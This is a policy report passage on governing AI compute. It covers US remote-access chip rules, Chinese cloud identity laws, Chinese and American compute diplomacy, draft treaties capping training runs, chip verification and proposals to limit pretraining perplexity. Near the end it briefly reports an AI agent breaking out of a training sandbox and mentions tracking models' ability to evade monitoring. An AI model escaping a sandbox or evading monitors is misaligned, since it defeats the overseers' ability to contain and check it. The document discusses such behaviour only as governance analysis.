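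"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP, BIS's measure of chip speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit also applies to the combined total of linked data centres. The limit equals about 758 of Nvidia's H200 chips or about 300 Blackwell chips. At 16-bit precision that is 0.75 EFLOPS, less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. A developer running 758 H200s for a year at 30 per cent of their nominal speed would complete about 7 × 10^24 operations, less than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies can comment on the rule, including this limit, until 19 January 2027.

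Unlike the Egan and Heim threshold, this one limits speed, so it applies from the first day of a rental. It covers both training and running models. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports must be monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

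### Effects on Chinese developers

Chinese companies were already rushing to secure Nvidia capacity abroad before the rule appeared, according to *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026). Nvidia was also tightening supply. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers.

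Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, is especially exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It usually leaves about six months between major releases, but expects that to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. The launch may now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026).

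These are forecasts from unnamed people at or near the companies, made within days of the rule taking effect. Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule allows licences and small rentals. GLM-5.5 was probably late for other reasons as well, since a rule that took effect on 19 November can hardly explain why a model due that month was still in training. American developers are also trying to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, which makes the effect of the rental rule alone hard to measure.

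### Objections and replies

Cloud customers pay partly for privacy, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim argue that their scheme needs only information the provider already has, such as chip-hours, the type of cluster and how its chips are connected. They admit that this information isn't always enough to tell training from running a finished model. The November rule has a similar problem, because a data centre that relies on the exemption for recommendation systems has to know what its Chinese customer's chips are doing.

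Customers could also divide a large job among several providers so that each part stays below the threshold. Bank customers split their cash transactions in the same way when American banks had to report those above $10,000, and Congress eventually made the practice a crime. Egan and Heim expect splitting to be harder with compute, because developers want one large cluster with fast connections and have to negotiate for thousands of chips in advance. They suggest that providers compare customer lists, using cryptographic methods that reveal only the names they have in common, though American competition law might need clarifying first. The November rule's provision on linked centres also makes splitting harder. If a developer rented 700 H200s in each of ten centres and connected them for a single training run, the ten would probably count as one centre.

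Hidden ownership is harder to deal with. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam 2026) describes one company that was among Nvidia's "preferred partners" and another that changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal duty to report beneficial owners would expose such arrangements, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

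Compliance also costs money. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to be much cheaper because only a handful of customers train models on the scale of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. The November rule will affect many more data centres than their scheme would. Renting 758 H200s costs about $13 million a year, assuming $2 an hour for each chip, and an operator has to check who owns every customer of that size to find the Chinese ones.

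Customers may move to providers with fewer rules. Egan and Heim wanted the United States to agree on common standards with its allies and, only as a last resort, to withhold chips from countries that refused. BIS acted alone, but its rule applies to the chips wherever they are, so switching from a provider in Malaysia to one in another country does not help a Chinese company that still needs Nvidia hardware. The company could switch to Chinese chips, as Egan and Heim feared, but those are scarce too.

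### Identifying cloud customers in China

Chinese law has for years required cloud customers to identify themselves, for reasons unrelated to AI. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires real identity information from people who sign up for internet access, domain names, phone lines, or messaging and publishing services. Companies must refuse service to anyone who does not provide it. The 2022 law against telecom and online fraud explicitly covers cloud services and server hosting.

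| Chinese rule | Who has to register or identify themselves | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Users of internet access, domain names, phones, messaging and publishing | Anonymous crime and forbidden content |
| Anti-fraud law, 2022 | Customers of cloud services, server hosting and similar services | Fraud |
| Telecom business licence | Companies that rent out servers or cloud capacity | Unlicensed or unreliable operators |
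| Compute interconnection platforms | Suppliers and resellers that join | Idle machines and unmet demand |

None of these rules has a compute threshold. A student who rents one cheap server and a company that rents 10,000 AI chips both have to give a real name, and the size of the company's order adds no further duties. Fraud and illegal publishing need very little compute, so a threshold would miss them. The nearest American equivalent is Executive Order 13984, which was also meant to stop criminals from renting servers anonymously.

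Licensing gives the state some control over the sellers. In 2017 MIIT told licensed data centre operators to stop subletting capacity through chains of resellers. These chains made it difficult to tell who was running what. The new interconnection platforms allow resale again, but resellers must register. The 2023 Action Plan also called for a common system of identity authentication for pooled compute, as part of making machines in different places work together.

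Chinese authorities may be able to learn as much as American officials would under the Egan and Heim scheme. Xiamen's daily reports already cover each customer's identity and chip use, but not its beneficial owners or whether it is training a dangerous model.

### One rental under three sets of rules

If a Chinese developer rented 10,000 H200s in Malaysia for 90 days to train a model, the chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^25 operations at 30 per cent of their nominal speed.

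The rental is about 13 times the export rule's limit, so the operator needs an American licence, or the exporter does if the chips have not arrived yet. Because the data centre is in Malaysia, the shipment needs a licence regardless of the rental, unless the operator has its headquarters in the United States. BIS would consider where the customer's parent company is based, but not how capable the model turns out to be. The developer would need a licence to buy even a few of the chips itself. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) confirmed that this requirement applies to companies with Chinese headquarters wherever the chips are going.

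Under the Egan and Heim scheme, the provider would count 21.6 million chip-hours, or up to 7.7 × 10^25 operations, and identify the developer and its owners well before the end of the run. It would then report the customer because of its links to China, but would have to refuse the customer only if it was on the Entity List. Z.AI has been on that list since January 2025, so it would need a licence. But the scheme binds only American providers, so a Malaysian company could ignore it unless Malaysia adopted similar rules.

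China's real-name laws do not apply to the Malaysian data centre, but the developer would have to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before sending abroad training data that contains personal information on more than a million people. The assessment covers the data leaving China, not the model.

Renting compute abroad gives a Chinese company capacity that it can't get at home, though it adds nothing to the national network. In the 2023 Action Plan, MIIT and its partners went further and encouraged Chinese companies to build computing facilities abroad, especially in countries that belong to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Malaysia is a member, but a Chinese company that builds a data centre there needs an American licence to fill it with Nvidia chips, and Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad.

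## Sharing compute across borders: Chinese diplomacy and American AI exports

Chinese companies rent much of their most advanced compute abroad, but the Chinese government offers compute to poorer countries and criticises states that withhold it. The American government also wants other countries to use its technology, and since 2025 it has had a programme to sell them chips, models and software together. Wang and Jiang, researchers at Fudan University, write that compute is concentrated in a few countries and companies while many developing countries face high costs and weak infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States or China.

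### From "equal rights" to compute services

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing in October 2023, as International Business Times reported. BIS had released its wider chip rule the day before. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says every country has "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The ministry also calls for help for developing countries, but the text never mentions compute. An equal right to develop AI obliges other states not to interfere, but does not oblige anyone to supply chips. Given its timing, the Initiative was at least partly a complaint on China's own behalf.

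In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, institutions and equipment to use AI. The non-binding resolution asks states to assist developing countries and to promote a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. It passed by consensus, with American support. China and the United States could both accept it because it does not settle whether chip controls are discriminatory.

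China followed it that September with a capacity-building plan of its own, which covered infrastructure, industry, training, data and security, according to Global Times (2025). Compute appeared by name in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which a conference in Shanghai issued and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. Four of its thirteen points bear directly on compute:

- faster construction of clean power, networks, intelligent compute and data centres around the world, and a "unified computing power standard system"
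- fewer technology barriers
- common standards for the energy and water efficiency of AI
- joint infrastructure projects in which the leading AI countries help developing ones

The clause on standards could matter most for an agreement, though the plan does not explain it. Chinese, British and American figures for compute use different numerical precisions, and a common unit would remove that obstacle to comparing them. But in Chinese domestic policy, "compute standards" also means identifiers, interfaces and billing rules. Adopting those would make it easier for a country to connect to Chinese platforms, but would not necessarily make its compute figures comparable with those of other countries.

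In July 2026 the NDRC and other departments issued a plan for AI cooperation with eight "actions", one of them on compute. In the NDRC's text, as Yicai published it, the departments promise to link computing facilities, provide developing countries with 普惠 (roughly, affordable and widely available) compute services, and build infrastructure that runs on green energy. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", meaning the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries had founded the day before.

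| Text | What it asks for or offers on compute | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Equal rights to develop AI and no supply-chain barriers; compute not named | Chinese government position |
| UN resolution, 2024 | Help for developing countries, open business environment | UN recommendation |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Infrastructure, clean power, common compute standards | Conference document |
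| NDRC cooperation plan, 2026 | Affordable compute services for developing countries | Ministry plan without amounts or deadlines |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Wider access to AI technologies and services | Treaty; China has ratified it |

Chinese planners have set a domestic target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, but the NDRC has given no figure for the compute it offers abroad. Xi gave none either in his speech at the same conference, printed by China Daily as *Full text* (2026). He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres with six regional organisations, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. All of these use much less compute than a national AI cluster.

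### The new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. WAICO's objectives include increasing access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states.

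The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries among the first signatories. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at the end of July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November. Three days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. He also said China would work to get the organisation operating, with a focus on the Global South.

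No major Western democracy has joined WAICO. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society sets out two readings of the organisation. In the first, China wants to set standards and lock in dependence before the UN can produce anything binding. In the second, WAICO would do much the same work as a proposed UN fund and could work with it. He thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second about the programme's content, and he recommends that Western states take part as observers. The programme has little content so far, so his second judgement depends on what WAICO does once it has staff and money.

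### What the United States sells

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. They name the countries they want to sell to and who would build, own and operate the data centres. The government can support chosen packages with loans, guarantees, equity investment and diplomatic help. Every package must comply with American export controls.

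The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export programme by July 2026, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, called the contest with China "a race America has to win". 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reported that in November the department chose the first 33 packages and said that from 30 November companies could apply for support for particular deals. Federal help remains conditional even for companies in the programme, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026).

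The AI Exports Program is a sales programme and does not promise lower prices for poorer countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, criticise it from the opposite direction to most foreign observers. They want the government to use it as economic statecraft, and worry that it will approve deals companies would have made anyway. On that view, a subsidy is better spent on a country choosing between Huawei and Nvidia on price than on a Gulf state that can already afford a large cluster.

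### Gifts, credits and a UN fund

Western governments and companies have also offered compute as aid. In September 2024 the State Department and eight American technology companies announced a partnership worth more than $100 million, which was to give developing countries compute credits, models, training and help with local data. At $2 an hour, $100 million would rent about 5,700 H100-class chips for a year, but much of the money was for other things, so the actual amount of compute was smaller. Italy and the UN Development Programme opened an AI centre in Rome in 2025, partly to help African start-ups find compute.

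The UN's proposal is larger and less tied to any supplier. In 2024 an expert body that Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed recommended a global fund for AI, to which governments and companies would contribute money or services. Among other things, it would pay for shared compute on which developers from countries without enough capacity could train and fine-tune models. Guterres has since set a target of $3 billion. At the same rent, that would cover about 171,000 chips for a year, a little under 1 per cent of the world's stock, though any spending on skills and data would reduce the number.

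Graylin reports that Guterres promoted the fund at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026, and that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a related training network. In the more than 1,500 submissions to the dialogue, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritised capacity-building. The demand for access therefore comes from many governments and did not originate with Beijing.

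### Who pays, and on what terms

The NDRC's plan does not specify who would finance compute for developing countries, but earlier projects give some idea. Huawei built Kenya's national data centre at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi, under a 2019 deal with low-interest Chinese finance. In 2021 Senegal opened a government data centre with Huawei machines, paid for with a Chinese loan of about €70 million. Under the usual terms of such loans, the Export-Import Bank of China lends the money, a Chinese company does the work, and at least half of the purchases normally come from China. The borrower repays the loan and owns the building.

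These centres store government data and run public services, mostly on ordinary processors, so they are better evidence about Chinese lending than about AI compute. The American programme ties its support similarly, because American export loans and guarantees are meant to sell American goods.

| Offer | What the recipient gets | Main condition | Amount of AI compute promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-financed data centre | Building and equipment | Repay the loan, use a Chinese contractor | None specified |
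| NDRC compute services | Probably remote use of shared machines | Not published | None specified |
| American AI Exports Program | Chips, cloud, models and applications | Pay for them, obey US export controls | Depends on the deal |
| Proposed UN fund | Subsidised use of shared machines | Still to be decided | None; target of $3 billion for all purposes |

### Equal access in practice

The chip shortage that has kept Huawei from exporting its AI chips also limits the Chinese offer. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. For now, China uses more compute from abroad than it supplies, and some of the chips that Chinese companies rent are in developing countries such as Malaysia.

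China could still keep a modest promise by giving foreign users access to machines in China. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led body, presents domestic "green computing power" and open models as the two pillars of global AI cooperation. Sharing one per cent of China's 2,592 EFLOPS would provide about 26 EFLOPS, equivalent to some 26,000 H100s, and would hardly slow domestic users. An African university could run models on these machines over the internet, but it would send its data to China and depend on a Chinese operator to keep its account open.

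China's own export controls on chip materials are also hard to reconcile with the 2023 Initiative's opposition to barriers. Graylin cites press reports from July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, but says the AI companies he met had felt no pressure to stop releasing them.

American access is more explicitly conditional. When BIS announced the November rule on data centres abroad, it described the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The same rule adds licence requirements for five countries, two of which, Indonesia and Brazil, are founding members of WAICO. There is no evidence that membership influenced BIS's choice, but officials in Jakarta could easily suspect it did. Washington has also relaxed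 curbs for the United Arab Emirates after its support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East (2026).

Third countries that choose one supplier may also have trouble with the other. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. BIS had issued its warning about using those chips the week before.

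### Dependence

In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer describes WAICO as a way to push the Global South onto Chinese AI technology, and the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make the world depend on that technology. She finds the offer more attractive than earlier, similar Chinese offers because many countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules they did not help write. She will believe it is working when a broader range of countries joins WAICO. The British think tank Chatham House criticizes the American offer in the title of *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). It points out that even the EU's planned gigafactories, together with France's projects, might provide only about 2 per cent of the world's compute.

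Beijing says it provides "international public goods". Xi opposed a "solo performance by a single country", and the NDRC promises to support countries that build their own versions of open models. Trump's order presents American exports as a way to reduce dependence on technology from "our adversaries". Trump thus acknowledges that dependence is at stake, but offers a different supplier.

How much a country depends on its supplier varies with what it receives. If it downloads a model's weights, it can keep using them after a quarrel with the developer. A data centre it owns will keep working for some years, but needs spare parts and software updates. A provider can cut off rented compute the same day. Egan and Heim saw that as an advantage for the United States, but a customer in Nairobi would see it as the main risk. China's open models therefore create less dependence than either country's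 cloud services. If the compute that the NDRC offers is remote, it creates as much dependence as an American cloud account.

### What a limit would look like from outside

A government that thinks it has too little compute would see an international limit as another way of denying it more. If states froze national capacity at today's level, for instance, the United States would keep its lead over China of about seven to one, and more than 180 other countries would share the remaining 18 per cent of world capacity. Xi has already warned against a "new historical injustice in AI", and he and other critics could describe such a freeze in those terms.

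States would find a limit on compute easier to accept if they also received a share of it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar exchange: states that gave up nuclear weapons kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and other members undertook to help them get it. Many of those states complain that they received too little help, so an offer to share compute would need an amount, a date and a guaranteed supply, which none of the current offers has.

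For most countries, a useful share of compute would not conflict with a limit on very large training runs. A national allocation of 1,000 H100-class chips, running for a year at 30 per cent of nominal speed, performs about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. Using all of it to train one model would stay just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Researchers would more likely use it to adapt existing models to local languages and run them in clinics and schools. Giving 200 countries this allocation would take 200,000 chips, about 1 per cent of the world's stock.

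The share of compute that would help a poor country would not satisfy China, which wants to train frontier models. When Chinese diplomats call for access to compute, they are arguing both that poor countries need some and that China objects to controls on the chips it wants to buy. Graylin found that his Chinese contacts most often asked for companies to be removed from American blacklists, and also wanted access to TSMC's factories. A UN fund would provide neither. But his contacts were also willing to invest with the United States in AI infrastructure for the Global South, under a new name that did not recall the Belt and Road or the Marshall Plan.

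## Limiting compute by international agreement: what would have to be shared

The detailed plans for limiting compute by treaty come from Western researchers, not from governments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of compute, along with emergency plans, whistleblower protection and talks on an agency to enforce it.

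Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, went further and wrote a complete draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and think AI developers are not on track to make it safe before they build it.

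### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. On H100 chips at 30 per cent of full speed and $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.9 million, and one of 10^22 costs about $19,000. Many university projects would therefore need approval.

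DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took four to five times the proposed limit of 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another with that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. They also expect models trained with 10^24 operations to be more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

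| | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Declared | Existing AI chips, and new ones as factories make them |
| Capped | Training runs, at 10^24 operations; chips outside monitored sites, at 16 H100-equivalents in one place |
| Inspected | Data centres, training runs between the two thresholds, and the work of AI researchers |
| Sanctioned | Diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans, then other means to "disrupt" the work |

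The limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is meant to keep hidden clusters too small to matter. Sixteen H100s running continuously at full speed would need two years to complete 10^24 operations, and more than six years at 30 per cent of full speed. But they would pass 10^22 operations in a week at full speed, or in 24 days at 30 per cent. The cluster limit therefore helps enforce the ban fairly well but does very little to enforce the approval rule.

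Better algorithms would weaken both. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of sixteen after about two and a half years. At the sixfold rate Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take about a year and a half. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. They therefore want to restrict research on AI algorithms too, and to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

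The research ban is the most controversial part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues dislike it themselves. They also concede that governments could use chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers to oppress people. They reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This argument persuades only readers who already expect superintelligence soon, because those who doubt it see the surveillance as a certain harm and the benefit as speculative.

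### What inspectors could check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines twelve verification methods without proposing a particular cap. It assesses whether each could detect a forbidden training run or data centre, and whether it requires the suspected state's permission. A state can use its intelligence services without permission, but needs it to inspect a data centre or chip factory. These inspections reveal much more if the chips keep logs that inspectors can read.

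*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of checks for rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. One layer consists of security features inside the chips, two of separate devices attached to them, and three of people, including whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several layers at once. A device on the network cables, for example, could record a digital fingerprint of the traffic between chips. The operator would declare what the chips had been doing, and inspectors would rerun a random sample of that work on trusted machines. If the results did not match the fingerprint, inspectors would know the declaration was false. The model and the customers' data would not have to leave the site.

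Much of this equipment does not exist yet or is untested against a determined opponent. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres and training spread over many sites as difficult cases.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors first exclude computers that could not support a large training run, such as home PCs, and then check that the remaining chips are not being used for one. This approach uses large training runs as a proxy for danger because nobody can yet define dangerous AI precisely enough to ban it directly.

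### A common unit

Negotiators could settle on units fairly easily. China's ministry measures compute in EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), and Scher and colleagues use H100-equivalents. An agreed table of chips would convert between these units. By TPP, the limit of 16 H100s would equal about 31 Huawei Ascend 950s or six Nvidia Blackwell chips. The agreement would also have to set the numerical precision at which training operations are counted.

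Governments might still disagree about which property of a chip to count. The same limit would allow about 106 of Nvidia's H20 chips outside monitored sites, and H20s are much better at inference than their total processing performance (TPP) suggests. That matters little for a ban on training. But Scher and colleagues say that if someone had already trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control inference as well, and TPP would be a poor unit for that.

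### A state's view of its own compute

A government cannot declare chips it does not know about. The Shenzhen monitoring platform missed more than a quarter of China's intelligent compute in mid-2026. Chinese officials probably know more about their national stock than American officials do about theirs, because the American requirement to report large clusters ended in January 2025.

Even good coverage may not be enough to enforce a ban at 10^24 operations. A single undeclared site with 10,000 H100-class chips would reach the limit in about four days at 30 per cent of full speed. Scher and colleagues therefore reject the argument that old chips will soon be a negligible share of the total, because they are concerned with the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share. They also reject voluntary registration, because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips.

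A complete Chinese declaration would also list smuggled Nvidia chips, and by declaring them their owners would admit that someone had broken American export law. Without some kind of amnesty, Beijing would have a reason to leave these chips out, and the United States would find the gap when it compared the declaration with its own estimates.

Electricity use could help to find undeclared sites if the cap is high, but it is nearly useless if the cap is low. To complete 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 43,000 H100-class chips, drawing some 51 megawatts with cooling, which is hard to hide from a grid company or a foreign satellite. A run of 10^24 operations would take a thousand chips about 39 days and draw 1.2 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories use. At declared sites, power readings can also show that a centre is using more energy than its reported work requires,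 as Wasil and colleagues suggest.

### Checks by outsiders: where is the chip?

Verifying a chip's location is the simplest check one country could make on hardware in another, and the two governments have already quarrelled over it.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have location verification before they are exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. Members of the House introduced a companion bill. On 23 July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location features to make sure chips were not in "countries of concern". The act is now part of the House's final defence bill.

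The usual way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. A signal takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back, so a reply within three milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Suppose an exporter sold chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia and put the server in Singapore. If a smuggler moved the chips to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved, since the network may be congested, but a chip that never replies quickly should be inspected in person. Someone who extracted the secret key could fake the reply from a computer near the server.

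The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip on 31 July 2025, partly because of American proposals for tracking chips. The CAC also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, and it asked the company for documents. The next day People's Daily published a commentary asking how it could trust Nvidia.

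Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and on 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building in back doors or kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, which failed after researchers found flaws in it. Reber distinguished back doors and kill switches from optional software that the owner controls. In December 2025 Nvidia announced such software, which customers can install to monitor their own chips, including their location.

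Neither side published evidence that the H20 contained a back door, and the CAC's argument was largely about what American law might require in future. Its suspicion was not absurd, however. A location check need not let anyone switch off a chip, but location checks and remote shutdown both depend on firmware (the chip's built-in software) that the manufacturer can update, and a Chinese buyer cannot easily tell what an update does. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to detect whether they were diverted to China.

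The checks Congress wants are also one-sided, since American officials would learn where Nvidia's chips are and Chinese officials would learn nothing. A treaty would need the same location checks in Huawei's chips, and Chinese engineers would have to inspect the firmware in American ones. Devices attached to the outside of the chips avoid part of this problem, because neither country has to trust the other's processors and both could build and examine the devices together.

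Location checks would not reveal what a chip is doing either. A Chinese company renting legally placed chips in Malaysia would pass, as would a declared data centre that ran a forbidden training job overnight. The checks are useful mainly for keeping an inventory complete, and inspectors would have to visit sites to verify how the chips are used. The New START nuclear treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At that rate it would take about three years to visit the 52 Chinese facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors have continuous physical access at first, until chips can report on their own use. It is hard to imagine an American cloud company admitting Chinese inspectors permanently, or a Chinese company admitting American ones. A Chinese engineer who talked to foreign inspectors might also break the 2023 counter-espionage law,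 which covers documents and data related to national security.

### Does the amount of compute indicate danger?

Compute was becoming a less reliable guide to a model's abilities even before reasoning models appeared. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that laws in several countries assume that more capable AI comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies are turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of change threatens their proposed treaty. They think it would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could get worse if governments wait.

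The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November would apply to pretraining loss instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats loss as equivalent to perplexity, since each converts into the other. At every step, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The measures are:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

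perplexity = e^loss

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities as models enter the range of 0.68 to 0.70 in loss on OpenAI's test. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities will be. He wants a limit because he also expects the current methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse.

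Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned this into a wider proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. Moving past each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards. They suggest perplexity as the shared measure. They did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty. They did mention that OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September, when an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox.

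#### The objections to perplexity

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures behind Kaplan's objection that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

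Kaplan expects a cap to cause a shift towards reinforcement learning, which worries him because he thinks that method is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

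In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result holds for the leading closed models, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if companies put all their effort into uncapped methods.

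Perplexity also depends on how a company divides text into tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one company splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

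Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could easily make a shared set of test texts, and they worry more about cheating. For instance, a company could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model's perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, so they would need to read the training code and data. The limit would also let unused improvements in algorithms pile up, and a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

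Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute alone, because so much recent progress came from using compute more efficiently. But Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have registered almost none of the gain from reasoning models in that time.

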